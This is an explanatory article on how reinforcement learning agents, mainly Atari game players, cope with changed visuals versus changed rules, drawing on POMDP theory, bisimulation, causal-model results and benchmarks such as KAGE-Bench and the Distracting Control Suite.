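# Robustness of reinforcement learning agents to changed rules and to visual distractions

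## How reinforcement learning agents see, act and are tested

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods for tasks that require a series of decisions, such as playing a game or running a data centre's cooling. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards based on the results, and over many attempts learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Research on robustness examines how well an agent performs when the environment differs from the one it learned in. The environment may look different or work differently. For example, a racing game might get a new colour scheme, or its cars might get weaker brakes. An agent that copes with the new colours may still crash with the weaker brakes.

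Much of the evidence comes from games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s, and those games are the running example here.

### The loop of observation, action and reward

An agent and its environment interact in discrete time steps. In each step, the agent receives the environment's current state and selects an action, and the environment then returns a reward and moves to a new state (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). This cycle repeats until the episode ends, for instance when a player wins or a robot falls over. Some tasks, such as traffic control, have no natural end.

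An agent selects its actions using a policy, a function learned in training that turns what the agent observes into an action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes the policy as π(u | x), the probability of action u in situation x, so the choice of action can be partly random. The policy usually stays fixed after training, and the agent's robustness then depends on how the policy responds to inputs that did not occur in training.

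The reward is a single number per step, and the agent's aim is to collect as much of it as possible over time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the aim as choosing the policy π that maximises

V(s₀) = E [ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ],

where s₀ is the starting state, R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and E stands for the average over everything that chance might do along the way. Many algorithms also discount the future, multiplying a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for a little over a third of a point today.

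The agent often has no direct access to the environment's state. Murphy separates the environment's internal state from the observation that the environment derives from it. The latent state is the set of internal facts that determine what happens next, and the observation function turns them into the picture or data the agent receives. In an Atari game, the latent state sits in the console's memory, and the observation function draws the screen. Some information is lost in the drawing. For example, a still image of Pong, the table-tennis game, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

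### From the screen to the joystick

Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that neural networks had a reputation for being too slow and too inaccurate for games. That changed in 2013, when faster graphics processors allowed the fairly simple network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) to learn Atari games from pixels alone. The paper's method of preparing the images became standard.

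The console produces a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, 60 times a second. Mnih and colleagues turned each image grey, shrank it, and cropped it to a square of 84 by 84 pixels around the playing area. The crop was square because their image-processing code required it. They then stacked the four most recent images so that the agent could detect motion, such as the direction of the ball in Pong. The full input is 84 × 84 × 4, or 28,224 brightness values.

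To save computation, the agent looks at the game and picks an action only once every few frames, usually every four, and the emulator repeats that action in between. A standard pixel agent, whose input is the screen image, receives four stacked images at that spacing, so it sees only about the last quarter of a second of play. Because the images are grey, a new colour appears to the agent only as a new shade, and two colours of equal brightness look the same.

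The stack goes into a convolutional network, a kind of neural network that slides small filters across an image and registers where each filter's pattern occurs. In the 2013 design, the first layer applied 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, the second applied 32 filters of 4 by 4 to the result, and a layer of 256 units combined the second layer's outputs. The last layer had one output for each joystick action, of which there were between 4 and 18 depending on the game. The network received the images, the changes in score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible actions, but no description of objects such as balls or paddles. This generality made the design appealing, but it also creates the robustness problem, because anything in those 28,224 numbers that correlates with reward can come to influence the choice of action.

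The same pipeline is still in use. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a rebuilt version of the Atari suite that runs on graphics processors, keeps the 84-by-84 grey images. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues describe the Atari games as the most widely used benchmark in reinforcement learning. The games are attractive partly because professional developers designed them for human players, so no researcher tailored them to a particular algorithm.

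### DQN, PPO and IMPALA

The agent learns by trial and error, without being given examples of good moves. The points that a move earns may arrive thousands of steps later. Three training methods are common in studies of robustness.

DQN (deep Q-network), the method of Mnih and colleagues, uses a network in which each output estimates the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes a particular action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. After each move, the algorithm can calculate a slightly better-informed estimate by adding the reward received to γ times the network's highest estimate for the next situation. Training adjusts the network towards these improved estimates, using moves drawn at random from a store of recent play. At first the agent acts entirely at random. Over the first million frames, the share of random moves falls to one in ten, and otherwise the agent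 takes the action with the highest estimate. The 2013 agents outscored all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three.

PPO, or proximal policy optimization, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the current policy plays for a while, then several rounds of updates raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. A clipping rule removes any gain from moving an action's probability more than a set proportion, for example 20 per cent, away from its old value, which keeps one batch of experience from ruining the policy.

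*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) presents a system for training at scale. Many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner, which corrects for the copies running slightly outdated versions of the policy. The paper also introduces a deeper network, with 15 convolutional layers compared with two in its smaller one. A comparison between an IMPALA agent and a DQN agent may therefore reflect differences in both the training method and the network.

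### Why a high score showed so little

In most of machine learning, researchers train a model on one set of data and test it on another. Reinforcement learning researchers did not do this for a long time. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that work on Atari and similar benchmarks evaluates a policy in the same environment it trained in. Mnih and colleagues used the same design and training settings for all seven games, which is a fair test of the method, but they tested each trained network only on the game it had trained on. By 2020, similar agents had reached superhuman scores on the whole Atari suite, still playing the games they had trained on.

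An agent can learn to score well on a familiar game in several ways, some of which are useless elsewhere. The crudest is to memorise a sequence of moves. Mnih and colleagues mention earlier programs that learned to exploit design flaws in several games while practising on an emulator that behaved identically every time. Researchers have since added some randomness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a protocol in which each game opens with up to 30 idle steps and the emulator repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent has just chosen. This prevents agents from succeeding by replaying memorised moves, but it doesn't vary the game's appearance or rules.

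*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) uses a subtler case, from Pong, as motivation. The computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Agents learned to steer by the opponent's paddle and largely neglected the ball. A cue like this, which predicts the right action in training but is not what makes the action right, is called a shortcut. The shortcut works as long as the opponent behaves as it did in training, so it can't be detected from scores on ordinary Pong. Looking inside the agent doesn't help much either. Importance maps, which show the parts of the image that weigh on a decision, highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that relied on the ball. Researchers have to change the game to find out which cue the agent depends on.

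Robustness is usually measured with a zero-shot test, in which the agent plays in a changed environment with no further training. Kirk and colleagues define this strictly, ruling out any use of data from the test environment beforehand. Blüml and colleagues, for example, train agents on the original games for 200 million frames, or nearly 39 days of uninterrupted play, and then run them on altered versions without fine-tuning.

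Adaptation is a different ability, which means changing behaviour after the change, using experience gathered in the new environment. An agent can adapt by resuming its training or, if its policy takes in a long enough history, by reacting to what has happened so far in an episode. The standard pixel agent sees only the last quarter of a second, so it has almost no scope to adapt within an episode. The literature does not always keep these terms separate (Blüml and colleagues write of "zero-shot adaptation"), so it is worth checking whether an agent in a given experiment had any chance to learn from the new game. Researchers can also train fresh agents on the altered game from the start. Delfosse and colleagues did this to confirm that agents could learn their variants at all, but it does not measure the robustness of a policy that learned on the original.

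### A red boxer and a road of stopped cars

Atari games have little built-in variation, so HackAtari adds some by overwriting values in the emulated console's memory while a game runs.

In the video game Boxing, two fighters score points by landing punches, and a fighter who reaches a hundred points wins by knockout. One variant turns the player's boxer red and changes nothing else, so any series of joystick moves that would win the original bout would also win this one. This is a visual change because it affects only the observation function. The dynamics (how the latent state changes, in response to the agent's actions and on its own) and the rewards stay the same.

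In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a ten-lane road, earning a point for each crossing within a time limit of a little over two minutes. A car that hits the chicken knocks it back. One variant stops all the cars without changing how they look, and Blüml and colleagues describe the crossing as trivial. This is a rule change, meaning a change to the dynamics or to the rewards. A person sees that the traffic has stopped and walks the chicken across. A policy may have learned on the original road to wait until a nearby car has passed, so it could wait indefinitely for a stopped car.

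An obvious remedy for the red boxer is to keep the colour from reaching the policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) run each image through an object detector and blank out everything that is not an object before passing the image to the convolutional network. In one version, they also replace the objects with plain white boxes. As long as the detector still finds the boxer, a red one and an ordinary one then produce the same input, so the policy cannot react to the difference. Inputs built from detected objects instead of the full image are called object-centric inputs.

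It is less clear whether an input that hides irrelevant detail could also help the chicken when the rules change. The cars are relevant objects, so they stay in the picture, and the policy may keep whatever it has learned about moving traffic. But the agents in Pong failed because they relied on a poor cue when a better one was on the screen, and a simpler picture might lead an agent to learn cues that still hold under changed rules.

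## Why a changed picture and a changed rule are different problems

Painting a boxer red and stopping the cars in Freeway alter different parts of a game. Researchers usually write those parts down as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a mathematical model of acting step by step on incomplete information. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, use a version with these main parts:

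- a set of latent states s and a set of actions a
- the dynamics P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- the reward r(s, a)
- the observation function O(o | s), the probability that the game draws picture o when the latent state is s

In this notation, a visual change replaces only O, and a rule change replaces P, r or both. If the map counts as part of the latent state, a layout change, such as a new maze, alters only the states in which episodes begin.

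Stopping the cars in Freeway changes the transition function P. The screen also looks different, because the cars no longer move across it, but the game still draws a car at a given position the same way as before.

### What a new picture does to a policy

A pixel agent's policy π(a | o) depends on the picture o, not on the latent state s. But the observation function determines which pictures the agent receives in each state, so the two together determine how the agent behaves there. Cherepanov and colleagues call the result the induced state policy:

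π_O(a | s) = ∫ π(a | o) O(do | s).

The integral averages over all the pictures the game might draw of state s. Suppose a platform game draws a bright background half the time and a dark one otherwise. At the edge of a pit, a policy jumps with probability 0.9 if the background is bright and 0.1 if it is dark, so its induced probability of jumping is 0.5. If a new version draws only dark backgrounds, that probability falls to 0.1 and the agent usually walks into the pit.

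Cherepanov and colleagues prove that an agent using π on the pictures produces the same distribution of states and actions as an agent that sees the latent state and follows π_O. The expected scores are therefore equal:

J(π; O, P, r) = J(π_O; P, r),

where J is the expected discounted reward. The proof follows the order of events within a step. The state gives rise to a picture, the picture to an action, and the state and action together to the next state. Since the picture affects the future only through the action, one can average it out.

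So the score that an agent loses to a visual change is the difference in score between two state policies, π_O and π_O′, on the same underlying problem, which is no harder than before. A perfect state encoder would recover the latent state from any picture in either version. A policy that acts on the encoder's output would behave identically in both versions, so the visual change would cause no loss.

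The encoder can only recover information that is in the picture. If a recoloured ball has the same brightness as the background, no encoder can find it in a grey image. Even when the encoder works, it restores only the score that the policy had in training, which may have been poor.

The theorem assumes a reactive policy, whose action depends only on the current observation. The argument also works for the standard Atari agent, which sees four stacked images, if the game renders its images deterministically and the four corresponding latent states count as one state. For an agent with a longer memory, the induced policy must depend on the history of states.

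A rule change, by contrast, leaves the induced policy π_O as it was but changes its score from J(π_O; P, r) to J(π_O; P′, r′). Reading the state more accurately doesn't help, because the agent was not misreading it.

### A game with two buttons

In a toy game, a disc appears on the left or right of the screen each round, and the player presses a left or right button. Pressing the button on the disc's side earns 1, and pressing the other earns 0. During training, left discs are always red and right discs are always blue, so a policy that presses left for red and right for blue scores 1 per round, as does a policy that goes by position.

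Swapping the colours makes the colour-based policy press the wrong button every time, so its score drops from 1 to 0. A perfect encoder, which outputs the disc's side whatever its colour, restores the score to 1. This works only because the disc's position is visible. If the screen showed just a patch of colour, no encoder could determine whether red still meant left or now meant right.

If we then restore the colours and swap the wires behind the buttons, each button registers as the other. The encoder still identifies the side correctly and the policy still presses the button on that side, so the agent scores 0.

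No memoryless policy can score well under both wirings. Suppose each wiring is equally likely and stays fixed for ten rounds. When the disc is on the left, a memoryless policy presses left with some probability p. Its average score is p under the normal wiring and 1 − p under the swapped one, so its expected score is 0.5 for any p. The same holds for discs on the right, so its expected total over ten rounds is 5 points. An agent with memory can press either button in the first round and work out the wiring from whether it scored. Its expected score is 0.5 in that round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 9.5 in total.

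*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment. An agent walks along a corridor to a fork and must reach either the upper or the lower end. In some episodes the up and down controls are swapped. The agent sees its position and its goal, but not whether the controls are swapped. A DQN agent without memory succeeded only 19 per cent of the time, while picking an arm at random would succeed half the time. The same observation called for opposite actions in different episodes, so training pushed the network towards both, and the agent often dithered at the fork until time ran out. A DQN agent with a record of its last three steps and its actions reached 88 per cent. A memoryless agent reached 100 per cent when an extra input showed whether the controls were swapped.

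The researchers also used a simple classifier to predict the wiring from the agents' internal activations. When an agent first arrived at the fork, the classifier did no better than chance, because the corridor gives no clue. Once agents with memory had tried an arm and come back, it was right at least 97 per cent of the time. All these agents had trained with both wirings. An agent trained only with the normal controls would have had no reason to learn to test them, however good its memory.

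Yamin and colleagues prove a general result behind this. Suppose two versions of a game require different actions in a state that every good policy is likely to pass through. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both versions must then tend to have different memory contents in each when it reaches that state. The result applies when the agent's shortfall is less than ½ργᵀg, where ρ is the minimum chance of reaching the state, T is the latest time the agent reaches it, and g is the value lost by a wrong choice.

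### Three kinds of rule change

Many rule changes are milder than a button swap. Yamin and colleagues call two versions of a game control-equivalent if the same actions are near-optimal in every state, even though the dynamics differ. Rule changes can similarly be sorted by how well the old best behaviour works under the new rules.

A rule change is *compatible* if at least one policy that was best in the original game still works. Doubling the reward for a correct press is a trivial example. In Pong, if the computer's paddle stops following the ball, only agents that took the shortcut of steering by that paddle fail. Stopping the cars in Freeway is also compatible, since "cross when no car is about to hit you" works whether or not the cars are moving. When an agent fails after a compatible change, its original policy is at fault, because another policy could have done as well in training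 and still worked after the change.

In a *visible* rule change, the old behaviour stops working, but the observation shows which rules apply. For example, a lamp on the button box might light up when the wires are swapped. A memoryless policy could then score 1 under both wirings if it responded correctly to the lamp. If the lamp never lit up in training, the agent had no chance to learn this response from experience, and it may fail even though it played the original game perfectly.

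In a *hidden* rule change, the old behaviour stops working and the agent can find out only by acting, as with unmarked wires or worn brakes on a car that looks like any other. A zero-shot test of a memoryless policy measures only how well the old behaviour suits the new rules, so a poor score is not evidence that the original policy was flawed. A fair test needs an agent that can adapt and enough time for it to do so. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an ideal planner, which maintains a joint belief about the current state and about which version of the environment it is in. In the button game, the belief about the wiring starts at fifty-fifty and becomes certain after one round.

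Whether a change is visible to an agent depends partly on its input. For instance, an agent can tell that a car is standing still from four stacked images, but not from one.

### Which differences an agent can ignore

To withstand visual changes, an agent has to treat some pictures as equivalent. The theory of bisimulation specifies which ones. Treat every picture as a state in its own right. Two states s and s′ are bisimilar if, for every action a,

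r(s, a) = r(s′, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a) for every group C of bisimilar states.

Two states are bisimilar if each action brings the same immediate reward from both and the same chances of landing in each group of bisimilar states. The definition looks circular, but a computer can find the groups by starting with states that have the same rewards. It then splits any group whose members have different chances of reaching the other groups, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces the concept to the study of concurrent computer processes around 1980. Merging bisimilar states is harmless because, as *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) puts it, "everything that can be done in one can also be done in the other".

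The button game has four pictures once both colour schemes are allowed, since the disc can be red or blue and on the left or right. Under the original rules, the two left pictures are bisimilar, and so are the two right ones. A policy built on these two groups cannot react to a colour swap.

But the definition includes both P and r, so new rules can require new groups. Suppose the game starts to reward the left button for red discs and the right button for blue ones, wherever they appear. The correct groups are now red and blue, and an agent that grouped pictures by side has discarded the color it now needs. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), which trains an encoder along these lines, lists among its limitations that the encoder drops whatever does not influence the reward, so it has to be relearned when the reward changes. If the wires are swapped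 instead, grouping by side is still correct and only the choice of button is wrong.

Exact bisimulation is also fragile, because a tiny change in one transition probability can make two equivalent states no longer equivalent. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, 2012) replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance that varies smoothly with the probabilities. It also bounds how much merging nearby states can change the optimal values. Later work, such as *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020), uses distances of this kind to train encoders.

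### Uncertainty about an unfamiliar game

A real encoder has had limited training, so it may encode a new picture incorrectly. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that this possibility alone can make memory useful to an agent, even if the rules never change and the picture contains all the relevant information.

In one experiment, an agent sees a picture of a garment and has to name it. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. A DQN agent that gets a new picture wrong keeps repeating the same wrong answer. It had learned the correct labels of its training pictures, where a different second guess never helped.

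Suppose that, based on its training, an agent judges a new picture 80 per cent likely to be a shirt and 20 per cent likely to be a coat. If it always answers "shirt", it is right on the first guess four times in five, but otherwise it loses points until the episode ends. Ghosh and colleagues derive the best memoryless policy, which guesses at random with probabilities proportional to the square roots of the likelihoods. Here it guesses "shirt" two-thirds of the time and "coat" one-third, and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average. An agent that remembers its first answer and rules it out if wrong averages only 0.2.

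The general model is the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). A prior assigns a probability to each environment the agent might face, and the training experience updates these probabilities. Each test episode then draws one environment from the updated distribution, and the agent isn't told which one. In the garment task, the candidate environments differ in which label belongs to which picture. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected test score equals its score in this POMDP, provided that the true environment is drawn from the prior.

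The best policy in such a problem generally uses memory, and it may not be the best policy for any single candidate environment. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a robot zookeeper looking for the otters. It can read a hand-drawn map or peek through the enclosure windows, and peeking works 95 per cent of the time. The robot learns to read every training map perfectly, so standard training favours the map. In a new zoo, peeking is better if the robot misreads more than 5 per cent of unfamiliar maps.

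The condition about the prior matters for rule changes because, if the prior gives swapped buttons no probability, the best policy in the epistemic POMDP does not account for them. The exact distribution is also very hard to compute for games with image inputs, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble of four policies, which they acknowledge is crude.

### What an agent must know to withstand many changes

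Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to cope with a sufficiently wide range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model records which variables influence which, and how strongly, so one can calculate the effects of intervening on a variable. The theorem covers local interventions, which remap a variable's values without regard to any other variable (for example, moving an object two steps to the right), and random mixtures of these.

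The agent's optimal policies for every such change are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the reward. If the policies are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to work out good policies for the changed environments and for new rewards that depend on the same variables.

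*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) works through a small example of the reconstruction. An agent earns 1 for correctly guessing a variable A, which is either 0 or 1 and which the agent cannot see. When another variable B is 0, A is 0 with probability 0.7. An outside observer wants to discover this probability by watching the agent. The observer sets B to 0 with probability q and otherwise forces A to be 1, and the agent knows q. Guessing 0 earns 0.7q on average, and guessing 1 earns 1 − 0.7q. The two are equal at q = 5/7, so the agent changes its guess at that value of q, and the observer can use it to calculate the 0.7.

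Atari games do not meet all of the theorem's assumptions. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which excludes almost any video game. They also assume that no single policy is best under every change. Ceriscioli and Mohan point out that otherwise an agent could be robust without a causal model by always following that policy. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred, so it directly covers visible changes. It extends to hidden ones, because an agent that copes without being told could also cope if it were told and ignored the information. Finally, the agent must handle every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, far more than any test suite contains. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have learned part of the causal model, but they do not prove it.

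A later paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), extends the result to agents whose actions do affect the environment, including agents in POMDPs. The algorithm in Ceriscioli and Mohan's earlier workshop paper needs to know beforehand which variables the agent's decision directly influences and how, and swapping buttons changes that influence.

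Yamin and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent knows which change has occurred. They prove that if an agent's memory contains enough information to predict the value of actions for a suitable range of simple goals, one can approximately recover the local dynamics from that memory. In their fork experiment, they trained a separate network to predict the agent's next position from its memory and chosen action. For one agent with a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the episode, the predictions at the fork were wrong 17 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for always predicting the most common outcome. For the memoryless agent, the predictions were no better than that baseline.

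## Tests that change only what the agent sees

A test of visual robustness alters only the observation function, as in the Boxing variant with the red boxer. Many benchmarks alter several parts of the picture at once, so it's unclear which change caused a low score. Cherepanov and colleagues built KAGE-Bench to alter one part at a time.

### One visual factor at a time

KAGE-Bench uses a side-scrolling platform game built for the benchmark. The player has 500 time steps to run as far to the right as possible over platforms of uneven height. The agent sees a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and can press any combination of left, right and jump. A single file holds the game's 93 settings, most of which control the picture. They offer 128 background images and 27 animated characters, along with colour filters, lamps and drifting shapes. The benchmark keeps the few physics settings fixed.

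The benchmark consists of 34 pairs of configurations. An agent trains on one configuration and is tested zero-shot on the other, which differs in exactly one visual setting. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a pilot run and kept some easy ones so that testers can distinguish an agent that generalises badly from one that never learned the game.

They then tested a PPO agent with a convolutional network that saw only the current image. Each pair took ten training runs of 25 million steps, and all the runs together took about 500 GPU hours. For each run and measure, they recorded the agent's best value at any checkpoint. This makes the results on the new pictures somewhat optimistic, because someone deploying an agent could not use the test results to choose a checkpoint.

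| Suite | Pairs | Success, training picture | Success, new picture | Relative fall in success | Relative fall in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters (brightness, hue, noise and so on) | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 11.7% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| "Layout" (platform colour) | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 30.5% |
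| Distractors | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| Agent appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 2.4% |

Despite its name, the "layout" suite contains no layout change. Its one pair turns the cyan platforms red and leaves their arrangement alone.

Success fell by 53 per cent on average across the ten background pairs, but none of the pairs came close to that figure. In five of them success fell by more than 90 per cent, and in the other five by less than 20. The agents in the five pairs with the large falls had all trained against a plain black background. Those that had trained with one background image lost about a tenth of their success when another image replaced it, and those that had trained with three lost none. A likely reason is that everything that isn't black on a black screen matters to the game, so an agent never has to learn to ignore anything.

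The effects of the distractor pairs vary just as much. Adding characters of 27 kinds to the scene did not hurt performance, but adding seven shapes identical to the player cut success by 92 per cent. Part of that loss may come from missing information, because a single still image may not show which of the eight shapes the agent controls. Some of the filters also remove information. One multiplies each colour value's distance from mid-grey by 128, which drives almost every value to its minimum or maximum. But a filter that rotates every hue by 180 degrees leaves most objects easy to tell apart, and success still fell from 0.86 to 0.01.

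Cherepanov and colleagues warn against treating the order of the suites as a general ranking, because they used this same kind of agent to select the pairs. Changing the training can change the order. An agent trained with patches of random colour over its images improved on seven of the eight hardest pairs, but on the red platforms it succeeded only 4 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for the plain agent.

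### Moving forward without finishing

When a filter removed all colour from the picture, the agents' success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.02. Their average distance fell only 13 per cent, from 499 units to 436, so measuring distance alone would have made the decline look modest.

The return, or total reward, is not a much better guide to whether the agent finishes. With the default settings, the agent earns 0.2 points for each unit of new ground. It loses 10 points for each jump, 5 for each step in which it makes no horizontal progress, and 0.1 for every step. It gets no bonus for finishing. The 63 units that the agents lost when the colour disappeared were worth only about 13 points, slightly more than the penalty for one jump.

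Two changes can therefore lower the return by similar amounts but affect success very differently. Replacing one background image with another lowered the return by 170 points, and success fell from 0.94 to 0.85. Turning the platforms red lowered it by 161 points, and success fell from 0.86 to 0.32. The return can also change little because the agent failed in both versions. In several pairs, the agent never learned the game in some training runs, which lowers both averages.

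The success rate can also mislead. An agent succeeds if it travels 490 units, and the best agents cover about 499 in the 500 steps available, so losing a dozen steps is enough to fail. An agent with a success rate near zero is therefore not necessarily helpless. A fairly high rate doesn't show competence either, since a program that ignores the screen and always presses right and jump succeeds 59 per cent of the time, with a return of about −5,000 because it jumps so much. Cherepanov and colleagues report distance, success and return together for these reasons.

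### Simulated robots in front of moving backgrounds

Most other tests of this kind build on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk or swinging a pole upright on a cart. Scores run from 0 to 1,000. The original tasks have a fixed camera and a plain, unchanging background, so almost everything that moves in the picture matters to the task.

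*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds three kinds of variation: the colours of all objects, the position of the camera, and real video in the background. Each can stay constant during an episode or change continuously, and its strength is adjustable. The physics stays the same.

Stone and colleagues trained agents on the plain tasks and then changed one factor at a time. The best agents lost half their score when colour values could shift by up to 60 per cent of their full range. Unfamiliar backgrounds had a much larger effect, halving the score even when they made up less than a tenth of a blend with the original background.

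The suite's main benchmark applies all three variations at once in both training and testing, so it measures whether an agent can learn amid distractions, not whether it can cope with unexpected ones. The best method in 2021 averaged 820 on the tasks without distractions and 343 on the easy version with continuous changes. On the medium version, the agents barely beat one whose camera pointed away from the scene.

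The three distractions together also lowered the score more than their separate effects would suggest. Facing one distraction at a time, the best method kept 80 per cent of its score under camera changes, 97 per cent under colour changes and 87 per cent under background changes. If these proportions multiplied, it would have kept 68 per cent under all three, but it kept 42 per cent.

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (November 2026) improves on those scores, reporting an average of 701 on the same six tasks with background videos that the agent had not seen in training. The improvement comes from methods designed to handle distractions, since DreamerV3, a strong general-purpose method, averaged only 277 in the same comparison.

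A background video contains both clutter and predictable movement, and either could cause trouble for an agent. *StarWM* (2026) separates the two by adding a version that shows a random frame of the video at each step, which keeps the clutter but removes any pattern from the movement.

The DMControl Generalization Benchmark, from *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020), is a stricter test of how agents handle unfamiliar visuals, because they train only on the plain version. It has four test sets. Two of them, one easy and one hard, randomise the colours of the background, floor and body together, so a low score can't be traced to any one of these. The other two use video, which replaces the sky in the easy set and the whole background in the hard set. *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (2020) introduced another benchmark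 that tests each visual factor separately.

*Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) makes the video test harder by adding seven kinds of image damage to the background, including haze, rain and motion blur. On a door-opening task, the added damage widened the proposed method's lead over an earlier one from 32 per cent with the video alone to 337 per cent.

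### RL-ViGen and its mixed categories

*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of tasks: driving, indoor navigation, walking, tabletop work with a robot arm, and manipulation with a many-fingered hand. It varies appearance, lighting, camera view, "scene structure" and "embodiment".

Only the changes of appearance, lighting and camera view are purely visual. A change of scene structure also changes the layout, and the driving test changes the weather too. Agents trained on highways are tested in tunnels, on narrow roads and at roundabouts, in heavy rain at sunset. All eight methods did badly, but the test cannot show whether the new roads or the new weather caused this. A change of embodiment gives the agent a different robot arm. Yuan and colleagues used a controller that keeps the meaning of each command the same, but the new arm has different joints and proportions,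 so the picture and the dynamics may both change. No method handled this well either.

In 2023, no single method did best across all the tasks. *VIGOR* (Park, Noh and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark's protocol to compare nine older and newer methods, all trained on clean images. The Control Suite tests varied seven factors separately: body colour, background colour, background video, camera position, and the light's position, colour and movement. Average scores ranged from 599 to 778.

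The effect again varied widely between factors, which the averages don't show. TD-MPC2, which learns quickly on clean images, fell to a normalised score of about 0.05 when a video covered everything except the body, while the best method kept about 0.79. TD-MPC2 also fell to about 0.32 under strong changes to the colour of the background or the light. These results broadly agree with those from KAGE-Bench and the 2021 experiments, where agents also coped better with recoloured bodies or objects than with unfamiliar backgrounds. The games, agents and training methods all differ, so the agreement is some reason to think that the pattern isn't limited to one platform game.

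For the robot-arm tasks, Park and colleagues used ready-made scenes that change several factors together. Average scores ranged from 40 to 132, and most methods fell close to zero in the harder scenes. These tasks are more difficult to begin with, which partly explains the low scores, and this part of the test cannot separate the effect of that difficulty from the effect of changing several factors at once.

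### Why Procgen cannot name the cause

Procgen, a widely used set of video games from 2020, tests generalisation by training agents on some program-generated levels and having them play others. This reveals whether agents have memorised their training levels. But a new level can change both the map and the look, and Cherepanov and colleagues cite Procgen as an example of a test that entangles the two.

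If an agent scores 90 on its training levels and 50 on new ones, the drop could come from the new maps, the new look, or both. To separate these effects, researchers would need to redraw the old maps in the new style and test the agent again. A score of 85 would suggest that the new maps caused most of the drop, while a score of 55 would suggest that the new look did. The usual Procgen comparison doesn't include this test or one with new maps in the old style. Even with both tests, the two losses might not add up to the total, because visual distractions in Stone and colleagues' experiments did more harm together than their separate effects implied.

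A mixed test is more informative when the agent passes than when it fails, because an agent that scores as well on new levels as on old ones has coped with both kinds of change, at least over the range the generator produces.

### A perfect score under one set of physics

An agent that passed all 34 KAGE-Bench tests could still fail if the physics changed.

The visual tests in KAGE-Bench all use the same gravity, so they cannot be used to measure how an agent would handle a change in it. The default gravity is 0.75 and a jump starts at an upward speed of 7.5. Ignoring air resistance, the player is in the air for about 2 × 7.5 / 0.75 = 20 steps. If gravity fell to 0.5, which the settings allow, the same jump would last 30 steps. An agent that had learned to time its jumps for 20 steps would land ten steps late, even if it read every picture perfectly. It might recover by correcting its course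 in the air, or it might miss the next platform.

The Distracting Control Suite and the DMControl Generalization Benchmark also do not change the physics, so the same limit applies to them. Park and colleagues, whose method had the highest average in their own comparison, list changes to the dynamics and the task as future work.

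## Tests that change how the game works

Researchers can change gravity in KAGE-Bench by editing one line of a settings file. Atari games are compiled cartridge programs with no such file, and their source code is not openly available. Researchers have changed how these games work in two ways, by altering the console's memory while the original program runs and by rewriting the games from scratch.

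### Overwriting the console's memory

The Atari 2600 stores everything that changes during play, such as the height of a paddle, in 128 bytes of working memory. *OCAtari* (2023), a tool that lists the objects in a game, relies on a map of which bytes hold each object's position, colour or visibility. For HackAtari, Delfosse and colleagues used the same kind of map to write new values into memory.

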